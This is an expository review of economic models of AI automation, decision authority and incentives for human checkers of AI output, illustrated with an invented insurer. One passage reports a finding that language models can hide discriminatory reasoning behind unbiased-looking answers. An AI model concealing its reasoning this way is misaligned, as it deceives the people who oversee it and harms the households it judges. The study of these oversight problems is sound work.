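Agrawal and colleagues identify three penalties for fixing judgment beforehand. The system notices fewer improvements (the x at the start of the formula). When it misses one, it also stops and loses whatever would have followed (the fraction). It also captures less value from the improvements it does make (y, which reduces M_A). To outweigh these penalties, the system has to carry out the work much more cheaply or reliably than the worker does.

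Better tools for human workers can make full automation less attractive. Suppose a fraud investigator at the insurer has γ = 0.8, with no discounting (δ = 1). She makes four useful checks per case on average. Each brings in 10 and takes time worth 5, so she nets 20 per case. An automated system with x = 0.9 averages only 2.6 useful checks. If y is also 0.9 and running the system costs 0.5 per check, it nets 8.5 on each, or almost 22 per case, and the insurer automates. But if better software cuts the cost of the investigator's time from 5 to 4 per check, she nets 24 per case and the insurer keeps her.

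To support this, Agrawal and colleagues note that retail banking employment rose after cash machines arrived, and that AT&T took nearly a century to fully automate telephone switching. These examples show that partial automation can last a long time. They are weaker evidence about AI because cash machines, unlike AI, cannot learn from the people who work beside them.

### When one weak step spoils the whole

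Each of the investigator's checks adds value separately, so a poor check takes little away from a good one. In other work the steps depend on each other, and one poor step can reduce the value of the rest. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, aleximas gives the examples of cooks who follow most of a recipe and drummers who are mostly on the beat. Economists call this an O-ring technology, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The idea comes from a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer.

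*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) concludes that comparing people with machines one task at a time is incomplete, because automating one task changes the return to automating the others. In the model, product quality is the quality of every task multiplied together, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks she still does.

For example, suppose a claims handler collects the documents, assesses the damage and writes to the household. If she spends a third of her time on each step, she does each at a quality of 0.8, and the overall quality, which is the product of the three, is 0.51. The insurer then has an AI system collect the documents, which it does worse than she did, at 0.7. If the extra time lets her do the other two steps at 0.9, overall quality rises to 0.57. If the system also writes the letter at 0.7, and she does the assessment at 0.95, overall quality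 falls to 0.47. The insurer would automate the letter only if the saving in wages made up for the worse result.

The judgment that remains can become more valuable. When the documents and the letter both have a quality of 0.7, raising the quality of her assessment by 0.01 adds about 0.005 to the quality of the whole. If both systems improve to 0.95, it adds about 0.009. This is why Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise under partial automation. It is also why they expect the usual indices, which add up the automation risk of separate tasks, to overstate job losses when tasks are complements. They also find that a firm may suddenly adopt several systems at once, even if the quality of each improves smoothly.

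A person may still lose a step to AI even if she does it better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several adjacent ones as a chain. The cheapest arrangement may leave AI to do a step within the chain that people do better. At the insurer, if the handler's assessment is worth $10 more than the system's but passing the file to her and back costs $15, the insurer leaves the assessment to the system. The value of her judgment therefore depends partly on where it comes in the process.

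### Whether AI systems acquire judgment

All of these models except the last reserve some judgment for people. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI agents will absorb that judgment. In their view, agents can already find opportunities by trying combinations within known limits, and will soon use world models (internal simulations of how the world responds to actions) to work out the best action for each state. The gap between fixed and human judgment would then shrink as firms record more of what their experts do.

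In the investigator's case, a small improvement in the automated system would change the insurer's decision. The better software made her worth 24 per case, against almost 22 for the automated system. If the same software also raised x from 0.90 to 0.93, the system would earn 24.7 and the insurer would automate. The 2025 paradox depends on the assumption that better tools improve M_H and leave the automated system unchanged. That assumption is strong when a single language model can power both the investigator's assistant and the system that replaces her.

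The dispute therefore depends on whether the shares x and y stay fixed as tools improve or rise with them, and on how fast they rise. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the shares are fixed. Catalini and colleagues assume that they rise, and also forecast that agents will soon master unfamiliar situations, but offer no measurements to support this forecast.

Agrawal and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a system could learn judgment from the cases in which people override it, but they named three obstacles: some events are too rare to learn from, some people refuse to give the system their information, and workers who suspect they are training their replacement have a reason to sabotage the training. Catalini and colleagues expect less resistance because they think experts will find it in their own interest to turn what they know into training data. They call the result the codifier's curse.

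An AI system can also keep taking over human judgment for a long time without replacing all of it. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which data both improve automated tasks and extend automation to new ones. They derive conditions under which automation stays partial forever. When it does become full in the long run, the share of tasks that people do falls slowly, as a power law. If the share were inversely proportional to the square root of time, for example, each halving would take four times as long as the one before. Data on how quickly agents learn this year would not show whether automation will stay partial or eventually become full.

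The disagreement is partly about what "judgment" means. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that people use the word for distinct things, including preference-setting, which means specifying goals and payoffs. A system might learn to predict how the insurer's managers weigh a wrongful refusal against a fraudulent payment, but that doesn't settle how much a wrongful refusal ought to count. If the managers or a regulator change their minds, the old records will mislead the system. Catalini and colleagues themselves leave people to resolve conflicts between values and to verify what agents have done. They expect verification to become the main bottleneck, and firms may be tempted to skip it. Their argument is therefore much stronger for judgment that consists of unwritten knowledge about the world, such as which payments will bring claims from the neighbours, than for decisions about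 whose losses count.

The evidence from 2026 is indirect. Demirer and colleagues find that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring steps, and when the steps suited to AI are close together. This fits their model of chains and suggests that firms may give up human judgment at some steps before AI systems match it, but it doesn't show that the systems have acquired that judgment. Bonney and colleagues find that most American firms using AI say they use it only to augment tasks. This fits the models of Agrawal and colleagues, but the finding would look the same if those firms were at an early stage of replacing people.

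*pAI-Econ-claude* (2026) describes an AI system for developing economic theory in which people make the decisions that are hard to reverse. An evaluation on matched tasks gave "qualified evidence" that the design improves the work. The design also includes automated checks, so the result is little evidence of how much the human decisions contributed.

Other evidence suggests that a model's apparent judgment can be misleading. Catalini and colleagues cite Botelho and Wang (2026), who found that language models can learn to avoid openly biased answers while keeping the discriminatory logic in their reasoning. An insurer that checked only the wording of such a model's refusals might conclude that the model treats households fairly.

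To measure x and y directly, the insurer could test both its handlers and each new version of the system on a kind of claim that first appeared after that version's training ended, then investigate every file fully. It would also have to record how much the same version improved the handlers' work when they used it as a tool. If the system closed the gap faster than the tool improved the handlers' work, the 2025 paradox would not hold for that insurer.

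## Who gets the final say, and what that does to human effort

An insurer that keeps a claims handler for her judgment must still decide whether she or the AI system has the final say. Her judgment adds nothing on a claim she hasn't investigated, and how closely she investigates depends partly on whether anyone will act on what she finds.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) develops the distinction in its title with a model of a boss and a subordinate, not machines. The two choose among projects that look alike until somebody investigates, and some are so bad that neither person would pick a project blindly. The more effort a person puts into investigating, the likelier that person is to learn what every project is worth. A boss who has formal authority and has learned the payoffs picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate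 has learned them, she approves his favourite, because it is probably worth something to her and a blind choice could be much worse. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and it gives the subordinate real authority.

If the boss gives up formal authority, she loses control over the choice, but the subordinate works harder because she can no longer overrule him. A boss who keeps formal authority can get some of the same effect by being too busy to interfere. Aghion and Tirole find that the best team size always leaves the boss overloaded, with more subordinates than she would want if their effort didn't depend on how closely she supervised them. When decisions are urgent, she also approves proposals after only a brief look.

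Supervision discourages effort here because the subordinate is searching for something nobody knows yet. Closer supervision makes people behave better when both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as a claims handler paying a friend's false claim.

### A handler and an AI system

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapt this model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. An AI system now investigates for the firm. It learns the payoff of every option with probability E, without effort, and everybody knows E. The firm first gives the final say to either the person or the system. The person then chooses her effort e, which is also her probability of learning the payoffs. The one without the final say reports what it has learned, in a form the other can verify, and the other then chooses an option.

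At the invented insurer, the options might be different ways to settle a claim, such as paying cash or sending an approved builder. The insurer's favourite is worth B to the insurer and βb to the handler. The handler's favourite is worth b to her and αB to the insurer. α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how closely their preferences agree. If neither the handler nor the system learns anything, the claim gets a default treatment worth 0 to both the insurer and the handler.

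When the handler has the final say, the insurer expects

e × αB + (1 − e) × E × B,

because she picks her own favourite if she knows it and otherwise accepts the system's suggestion. When the system has the final say, the insurer expects

E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB.

The handler increases her effort until a little more would cost her as much as it brings her. If g′(e) is the cost of that extra effort, she stops where

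g′(e) = (1 − Eβ) × b when she has the final say, and

g′(e) = (1 − E) × b when the system has it.

When she has the final say, finding her favourite brings her b, but with probability E the system would have given her βb anyway. When she doesn't, her findings count only if the system has found nothing. She therefore works at least as hard when she has the final say. Under either arrangement, she works less as E rises.

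Suppose, for illustration, that b = B = 1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, and that her cost of effort is g(e) = e²/2, so g′(e) = e.

| AI capability E | Her effort, handler decides | Insurer's payoff | Her effort, AI decides | Insurer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| 0.95 | 0.525 | 0.924 | 0.05 | 0.952 |

Without AI, she always finds her favourite settlement, and the insurer gets 0.90. With E at 0.5 and the final say still hers, she finds it in three quarters of claims, and the system finds a settlement in half of the rest. In one claim in eight, neither finds anything. The insurer is worse off than without AI, even though the system costs nothing. With E at 0.95, the system is good enough to make up for her lost effort, and the insurer does best by giving it the final say.

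Athey and colleagues show that the firm should prefer AI authority to human authority when

(1 − E) / (1 − E/α) ≥ her effort under human authority / her effort under AI authority,

and always when E is at least α. In the example, this happens once E reaches 0.875. (A special case printed after this condition turns the effort ratio upside down. It would give the system the final say even at E = 0.5, where the insurer gets 0.725 instead of 0.80.) But at 0.875 the insurer gets only 0.889, still less than without AI. It should therefore use no AI until E is about 0.89, and then give the system the final say at once.

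The loss from a middling system depends on how diligent the handler was without AI. If she cared half as much about the outcome, with b at 0.5, she would find her favourite in only half of claims on her own, and the insurer would get 0.45. A system with E at 0.5 would raise the insurer's payoff to 0.65 if she kept the final say.

Less effort is not always a bad sign either. Acemoglu and colleagues (2026) point out that people may put in less effort because AI lets them make good decisions without it. In the first example, if the handler keeps the final say, her payoff after the cost of effort rises from 0.50 to 0.53 when E goes from 0 to 0.5, but the insurer loses more than she gains.

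### Four types of AI, including worse ones

Athey and colleagues sort AI systems by who has the final say and whether the firm wants the system to be as good as possible. Replacement AI has the final say, and the firm wants it to be as good as possible, as with E at 0.95. With augmentation AI, people keep the final say, and the firm still benefits from improving the system because their effort responds only weakly to the improvements, as with the handler with b at 0.5.

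The other two types are deliberately worse than they could be. An unreliable AI has the final say but fails often enough to keep people working. Suppose the handler cares more than in the first example, with b at 1.25. She then works at full effort if E is 0.2 or lower. At 0.2, the system picks the insurer's favourite in a fifth of claims and she settles the rest, so the insurer gets 0.92. If E rose to 0.5 and the system kept the final say, her effort would fall to 0.625 and the insurer would get 0.78. The insurer would therefore turn down a free upgrade unless it raised E above 0.91. With b at 1, an intermediate E is never best, so the insurer wants either the most capable system or none.

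Antagonistic AI leaves the final say with people but recommends options they dislike, so that they work to avoid its suggestions. Miller (2020) reports an example from Athey, in which hiring managers prefer applicants who resemble them and an unbiased system recommends others. The system may then motivate the managers to read every application so they can argue for their own choice, but it doesn't reduce bias in hiring.

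The case for antagonistic AI is weaker in the first example. If E were 0.5 and the system's suggestions were worth 0.9 to the insurer but nothing to the handler, she would return to full effort and the insurer would get 0.90 again. But she would never use the suggestions, so the insurer could do just as well without AI.

### Ceding decisions to save attention

People may leave decisions to a machine even when they are fully loyal and willing to work. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal and colleagues extend their model of hidden opportunities and costs to a person responsible for many kinds of decision. Spotting a hidden feature matters more in some kinds than in others, and the more kinds she watches, the worse she gets at spotting hidden costs in each. The machine has real authority over the kinds she doesn't watch.

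They prove that she should watch only the kinds of cases above some cut-off in importance. She would still decide cases just below the cut-off better than the machine does alone, but by watching them she would lose more elsewhere than she gained.

For example, suppose a handler could watch four equally common kinds of claim, and catching every hidden cost would be worth $100, $80, $60 and $40 per claim, respectively. She catches 90 percent of hidden costs if she watches one kind, 80 percent with two, 55 percent with three and 40 percent with four. She does best by watching the first two, which brings in 0.8 × (100 + 80) = $144 for one claim of each kind. Adding the third kind would gain $33 on that kind but lose $45 on the first two. She therefore leaves the third kind to the system, even though watching it would improve those decisions.

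More complex work can give the machine more authority. If the $100 claims became eight times as common as each of the others, she would do best to watch only those. Agrawal and colleagues contrast this with the view that complexity preserves work for people. Better prediction gives the machine more authority only if she gains more from sharpening her judgment on the cases she already watches than from watching more cases.

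In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded boss loses some control but gets more initiative from her subordinates. In the attention model, the machine predicts equally well whether or not anyone watches it, so a firm that overloads its handlers gives up control without getting more effort.

### Recruiters with better and worse advice

The best-known test of whether good advice reduces effort is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software job, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with a tool that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time, or almost always, and told those with a tool how accurate it was. He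 paid them their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice. The estimates below adjust for the recruiters' characteristics.

| AI tool | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75 percent accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85 percent accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Almost perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

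Recruiters with the better of the two imperfect tools followed its advice more often and spent far less time on each application. The share of advice they followed is a rough measure of the tool's real authority. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. On a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, those with the worse tool scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

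The pattern fits the model of Athey and colleagues only in part. They predict the most effort when there is no AI, but these recruiters spent the most time with the 75 percent tool, and about the same time with the 85 percent tool as with none. They may have spent the extra ten seconds questioning advice they distrusted. The number of sections they opened in each application, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, did not differ significantly.

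Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures. He argues that the firm should have taken the recruiters off the task instead of trying to keep them attentive, because the 85 percent tool alone would have beaten the recruiters who used it by more than ten percentage points. He also points out that the instructions gave the better tool both a higher number and a more favorable description, so the effects of the two can't be separated. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more hopeful about the time result.

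Whether Collins's remedy carries over to insurance claims depends on what information the person has that the system lacks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who neglect how far the AI's information overlaps with their own. If the overlap is large, the AI alone does best as soon as it is more capable than the person. If the overlap is moderate, the AI has to be better by some margin before the firm should drop the person. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had only a short profile, so they had little private knowledge to contribute, whereas a claims handler who can phone the plumber has more.

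In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, yet still gave its predictions too little weight. They attribute this underweighting mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information. The best policy they found automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the rest, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the gain from dividing the cases.

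### How far the assumptions hold

The model of Athey and colleagues leaves out pay that depends on results, so the handler works only for her private benefit b. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that a person rationally accepts the AI's answer whenever her accuracy advantage over it is smaller than the cost of her effort divided by the value to her of being right. On the insurer's hard claims, the system is right 78 percent of the time and the handler 96 percent. If the effort of a careful review costs her the equivalent of $2, and being right is worth less than about $11 to her, she signs whatever the system proposes. The insurer then pays for both her review and the system's errors, a total of $150 per claim, compared with $60 with a careful handler and $110 with no handler.

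Paying her for good outcomes solves only part of this problem. Aghion and Tirole show that a large enough bonus for good outcomes makes a subordinate recommend what the boss wants. But she then also earns the bonus when the system finds the answer, as if β were 1, so the system becomes a better substitute for her own effort.

Paying people can change how they use AI advice. In one of the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), monetary stakes made participants more accurate only when they had AI advice, which the paper attributes to their overriding the advice more often. Dell'Acqua's bonus, however, did not stop recruiters from spending less time when they had the better tool. A firm could pay extra for independent decisions, but *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) cites work showing that the cost of sustaining effort can grow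 rapidly as AI gets more accurate.

People also care how their decisions look. In an experiment in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), the treated participants followed AI recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew the recommendations were 85 percent accurate, yet the answers they gave instead seem to have been right only about a quarter of the time. The task offered little return to extra effort, so differences in effort can't explain much of this. A handler with the final say may likewise overrule the system partly to show that she is needed.

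Athey and colleagues also assume that everyone knows how capable the system is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) drops this assumption and studies workers who misjudge the AI when they decide how hard to work. In the first example, if E is 0.5 but the handler believes it is 0.95, she puts in an effort of 0.525 and the insurer gets 0.71 instead of 0.80. If she thinks the system is useless, she works at full effort and the insurer gets 0.90. Dell'Acqua's own model also implies that distrust of AI improves decisions, but this is because he assumes that effort always leads to the right answer. The image experiment shows how distrust can do harm when effort can still lead to a wrong answer.

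The basic model assumes that the system always picks the option the firm likes best, and the conclusion is sensitive to this assumption. If the system with E at 0.95 chose settlements worth on average 0.9 to the insurer instead of 1, AI authority would bring in only 0.857. The insurer would get 0.90 with no AI, and 0.879 by letting the handler decide if she liked the system's choices as much as before. A flaw of this size would be hard to see in any single claim.

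Formal authority gives the handler limited protection against such a system. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers keep the right to sign off. If the insurer's system never lists an approved builder as an option, a handler who approves every settlement herself may never consider using one.

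The assumption about verifiable reports matters less for people than for machines. Aghion and Tirole find that a boss approves even a suggestion she can't verify, because she knows the subordinate would admit ignorance before proposing something at random. An AI system in the model likewise gives either the right answer or none. Actual systems also give wrong answers, and people often fail to notice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people the AI's top two answers on items where it had low confidence raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. People who answered smaller parts of the question, without seeing the AI's answers, showed no such gap.

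The handler can also keep information to herself. Aghion and Tirole ask when a subordinate would help a boss become better informed, and the same reasoning applies to a handler who could help engineers improve the system. If she has the final say, a better system can only help her, because she uses it when she has found nothing. If the system can overrule her, she gains from improving it only when β exceeds e. In the example, she would withhold her help until the system already found the best settlement in more than half of claims.

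## The cost of keeping human checkers attentive and skilled

A handler with the final say protects the insurer from the AI system's mistakes only if she looks for them and can recognise them. The insurer can't easily tell whether she looked, and she may lose the ability to recognise mistakes if the system does most of the work. Both problems can get worse as the system improves.

### The contracting paradox

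Suppose the system proposes a decision on every claim and errs with probability p. A handler can check the proposal before it takes effect. For illustration, a careful check costs her $2 worth of effort and catches 90 percent of the system's errors, which she then corrects. The insurer can't see whether she checked, so it pays her a bonus B whenever the final decision turns out to be correct. If she signs without checking, she earns the bonus with probability 1 − p. If she checks, the probability is 1 − 0.1p. Checking therefore adds 0.9p × B to her expected pay, and she does it only if that is at least $2:

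B ≥ 2 / (0.9p).

The bonus must be at least $22 if the system errs on 10 percent of claims, $222 if it errs on 1 percent, and $2,222 if it errs on 0.1 percent. The insurer also pays the bonus on almost every claim, because almost every decision is correct with or without her.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. The table shows how it affects the invented insurer, which loses $500 per error. The costs are per claim and exclude the handler's ordinary wage.

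| AI error rate | Smallest bonus | Cost with no check | Cost with a check the insurer can see | Cost with a check it must induce by bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | $10 | $110.00 | $13.00 | $20.90 |
| 10% | $22 | $50.00 | $7.00 | $27.00 |
| 5% | $44 | $25.00 | $4.50 | $46.70 |
| 1% | $222 | $5.00 | $2.50 | $222.50 |
| 0.1% | $2,222 | $0.50 | $2.05 | $2,222.05 |

When the error rate is between about 0.4 and 7 percent, a check prevents losses worth more than the effort it takes, but the insurer still does better without one because the bonus costs more than the check saves. The insurer might refuse a more accurate system. Cutting the error rate from 22 percent to 10 percent would raise the insurer's cost from $20.90 to $27.00, and a system with a 5 percent error rate would cost $25 without a check. An upgrade from 22 percent would save money only if the new error rate were below about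 4 percent, and the insurer would then drop the check.

The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists similar responses in its summary of Bastani and Cachon's work. A firm may limit or delay adopting advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

The paradox requires that the firm can't observe effort and that there is a limit on what it can fine its workers. If the insurer could see each check, it would pay $2 for it. If fines were unlimited, the insurer could pay the handler $2.22 per claim and fine her 2 / (0.9p) for each wrong decision. At an error rate of 1 percent, the fine would be $222. A handler who checked would pay it about once in a thousand claims, so she would net $2 per claim, the cost of her effort. At 0.1 percent, the fine would be $2,222 for a mistake on a claim that earned her $2.22. Few employees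 would accept that, and employment law may forbid it. The insurer could also turn part of her ordinary wage into a bonus, but only until her fixed pay reached the legal minimum.

When the firm can't fine her, the handler keeps the difference. At an error rate of 10 percent, she expects $22 for $2 worth of effort, and economists call the extra $20 a rent. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find the same effect in a model of investment projects. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the firm has to pay a larger rent to prevent shirking.

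More elaborate bonuses do not remove the problem. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that if pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, and workers don't mind risk, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. The paper also proves that pay must grow without limit as p falls under any scheme that depends only on which outputs are correct, including random spot checks and comparisons with colleagues. For workers who don't mind risk, however, the proven minimum for these schemes rises only with the logarithm of 1/p. Cutting the error rate from 10 to 0.1 percent multiplies the first minimum by 100 and the second by three, but the second result doesn't show that such a cheap scheme exists. Ordinary spot checks don't help because an inspector who draws claims at random also finds almost only correct decisions.

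### Paying for caught errors or independent work

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proposes planting errors as a remedy. In a small share of tasks, the firm deliberately makes the AI give a wrong answer and pays a bonus to anyone who corrects it. Suppose the insurer plants an error in one claim in twenty. A handler who checks a claim then earns the bonus with probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, so a bonus of about $44 covers her $2 of effort. The insurer pays an expected bonus of about $2 per checked claim, however accurate the system is, and pays no bonus to a handler who never checks.

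Planting errors makes checking worthwhile for the insurer when the error rate is 1 percent. Checking then costs $2.50 per claim plus the cost of preparing the planted files, compared with $5 per claim without a check. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the insurer should still skip the check, because the effort costs more than the errors it would prevent.

To plant errors, the firm must control the AI's output and know the right answer to each planted task. If it doesn't control the AI, it can add tasks that the AI is known to get wrong, but this changes the mix of work. Workers must know how often errors are planted and what they earn by correcting them. They must also choose their effort before they know which tasks are planted, because a handler who learned to recognise planted files would check only those. The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. If the insurer only planted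 wrong policy numbers, it would pay handlers to check policy numbers and learn little about whether they notice a mistaken finding of fraud. The insurer would also have to use old or invented files, or intercept the planted wrong decisions before they reached a household.

The paper tests the scheme on data from a survey after the 2020 US election and from research on proteins, with a fixed budget for buying human labels. The scheme reached the same statistical precision as the other methods tested for about 80 percent less money on the survey data and about 70 percent less on the protein data. But both tests used simulated workers who were assumed to respond to the bonus as the theory predicts. The savings are therefore evidence about the scheme's statistical performance, but they don't show whether real employees would stay attentive.

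*When Thinking Pays Off* proposes a bonus for correct decisions that people make independently. If deciding alone takes effort worth λ to a person and she is right with probability P, a bonus of λ/P will, on average, offset the effort she would save by accepting the AI's answer. For a claims handler who is right on 96 percent of claims and whose effort is worth $2 per claim, the bonus is $2.08. The bonus doesn't grow as the AI improves, because the firm can see whether she decided the claim herself and ties the bonus to that choice.

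An experiment tested this with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify 30 distorted images with help from an AI system. People and the AI did about equally well on ten of the images, the AI did better on another ten, and people did better on the rest. One group received 6 pence for each correct answer. The second received 3 pence, plus another 3 pence if they had solved the image independently. The third also received 3 pence, plus a bonus of 6 pence for independent work, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low. People in every group could earn up to £1.80.

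The targeted bonus made people less likely to follow the AI where their own judgment would have been better, and improved the joint results. The flat bonus encouraged participants to pursue the reward at the expense of accuracy, probably because it also paid them to work alone on images that the AI classified better. An insurer using the targeted bonus would need to record the handler's decision before showing her the system's, or she could copy its answer and collect the bonus. It would also need to know which claims are difficult for the system. According to the Wharton summary, checking costs less when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail.

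### Who checks and who hands over

So far, every handler has been equally good at checking. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), workers differ in how well they detect the AI's errors and how quickly they do the task themselves. Each worker can do the task by hand, give it to the AI without checking, or give it to the AI and check the result. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand.

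Workers choose what is best for themselves. Good checkers use the AI and check its output. Poor checkers do the task themselves if they are quick at it, and otherwise give it to the AI without checking the result. Partial delegation is never best in the basic model, because if a worker gains from handing over one task, they gain from handing over all of them. A small change in the AI or in the worker's speed can therefore make a worker switch completely from doing the work themselves to approving the AI's output unread.

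In the worked example, the worker gets 75 percent of tasks right alone and the AI gets 65 percent right. The employer gains more from success and loses more from failure than the worker does. Two workers are equally accurate and equally slow by hand, so each is worth 6.75 units to the employer without AI. If they checked as hard as they could, one would catch 23 percent of the AI's errors and the other 67 percent. With AI, the first worker finds that checking isn't worth the effort and leaves every task to the AI, so her value falls to 4.9 units. The second checks less hard than she could but still catches 58 percent of the errors, and her value rises to 8.5 units. The employer requires a value of at least 6.4 units. A worker who could catch 38 percent of errors would fall just below that standard, and one who could catch 41 percent would be just above it.

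Better AI can make some workers less valuable. Suppose a fast worker could catch only 17 percent of the AI's errors. When the AI gets 65 percent of tasks right, she works by hand and her value is 7.2. If the AI improves to 70 percent, she is better off handing the task over, because she saves all the effort of doing it but bears only part of the loss from the extra failures. Her value then falls to 6.2.

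Huang and colleagues find that when employers can observe checking, rewarding it leads more workers to check and fewer to lose value. When a worker has to improve to meet the employer's standard, training her to check is often cheaper than training her to work faster. They also use data from a clinician reading chest X-rays, but only to illustrate how to estimate the model's parameters. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 of 38 cases. With AI, the clinician did so in 15 cases and spent about a third less time per case. The AI alone did so in 14. The clinician seems to have relied on the AI and checked it too little, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

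### When there is more to check than people can read

Even skilled and well-paid checkers have limited time. The best records of what happens when AI increases the volume of work come from software development. Developers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can review before the changes become part of the main program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer had nearly doubled by the tenth month, and by the end of the study period the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored.

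Human review did not keep pace with output. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and within months of the announcement automated review covered more of them than human review did. A larger share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Yet developers did not reverse or repair a larger share of changes after merging them. Automated review may have caught the errors that people used to catch, or human review may never have prevented many. Some flaws, especially in security, may also take longer to appear. He and colleagues can't say exactly how much of the extra output AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it. The company also gave developers unlimited access to AI tools, which made it unusually favourable to output growth.

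Other projects show thin review too, though the comparison with human-written code is less clear. In popular code repositories, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of about 33,600 pull requests written by AI agents, though somebody may have read them without leaving a comment. Agents wrote 72 percent of the review comments that did exist. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that across 224 organisations, people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific contributors may have produced it. But the number of human comments per thousand lines of code fell for every kind of pull request, including those with no trace of AI.

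People may also choose to divide their attention among too many projects. In the model from *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, workers who overrate the AI do this, so over some range a larger AI system lowers the total value of their work. A firm can get them to take on fewer projects by correcting their beliefs or charging them part of the AI's running cost.

If the insurer doubled the number of prepared refusals without hiring anyone, the handler would have 36 seconds for each instead of 72. Hiring more people helps only if it adds the right kind of checking. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give the example of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Submissions rose by 59.8 percent between 2024 and 2025, and the number of reviewers more than doubled after the conference began requiring reciprocal reviewing. But the number of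 area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help reach decisions, rose by only 31.9 percent, so each had 14.1 submissions instead of 11.6.

### Why fallback skill may need more practice as AI improves

Fallback skill is what lets a handler decide claims herself when the system is unavailable or meets a case it can't handle. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model how it changes for workers who are less productive than the AI when it functions. Let H be the share of the work that the firm routes through the worker and f the probability that the AI fails. This is a failure the firm notices, unlike the silent errors in p. The worker loses skill in proportion to m × (1 − H), because she gets no practice on work she doesn't do, and gains skill in proportion to n × f × H, because she learns from having to work without the AI. Here m is the rate of forgetting and n the rate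 of learning. Her skill stays constant when the two are equal, which happens at

H = m / (m + n × f).

With the values from Singh and colleagues' example, m = 0.3 and n = 0.5, people have to be engaged in 57 percent of the work when the AI fails 45 percent of the time. That share rises to 86 percent when the AI fails 10 percent of the time and 98 percent when it fails 1 percent of the time. In *The Institutional Window*, Bauer (2026) uses the formula to get 92 percent for radiology, assuming that AI fails 10 percent of the time, and 75 percent for software development, assuming that it fails 30 percent of the time.

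The result depends heavily on how people learn. In the basic model, workers build skill by dealing with failures, so a nearly perfect system gives them almost no practice. Singh and colleagues also consider a version in which workers learn from being involved while the system functions. With the same m and n, the required share in that version is 37.5 percent, however rarely the system fails. A handler probably also learns from deciding ordinary claims with the system switched off. The high percentages therefore apply to firms that rely on real failures for practice, and a firm that arranges practice separately may need a much smaller share.

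A firm gains less from preserving its workers' skill as failures become rarer. Suppose the insurer has its handlers decide 1,000 ordinary claims a year by hand for practice. With the earlier numbers, each costs $60, including the loss from errors, instead of $11 with the system, so the practice costs $49,000 a year. Suppose also that practised handlers would notice the fault that causes 50,000 wrong decisions soon enough to halve its $25 million cost. If the chance of the fault is 1 percent a year, the practice saves an average of $125,000 a year, more than it costs. At 0.3 percent, it saves only $37,500, and the insurer would stop. In the model of Singh and colleagues, too, a firm whose workers can't leave cares only about how often the AI will fail, not how good its work will be when it functions.

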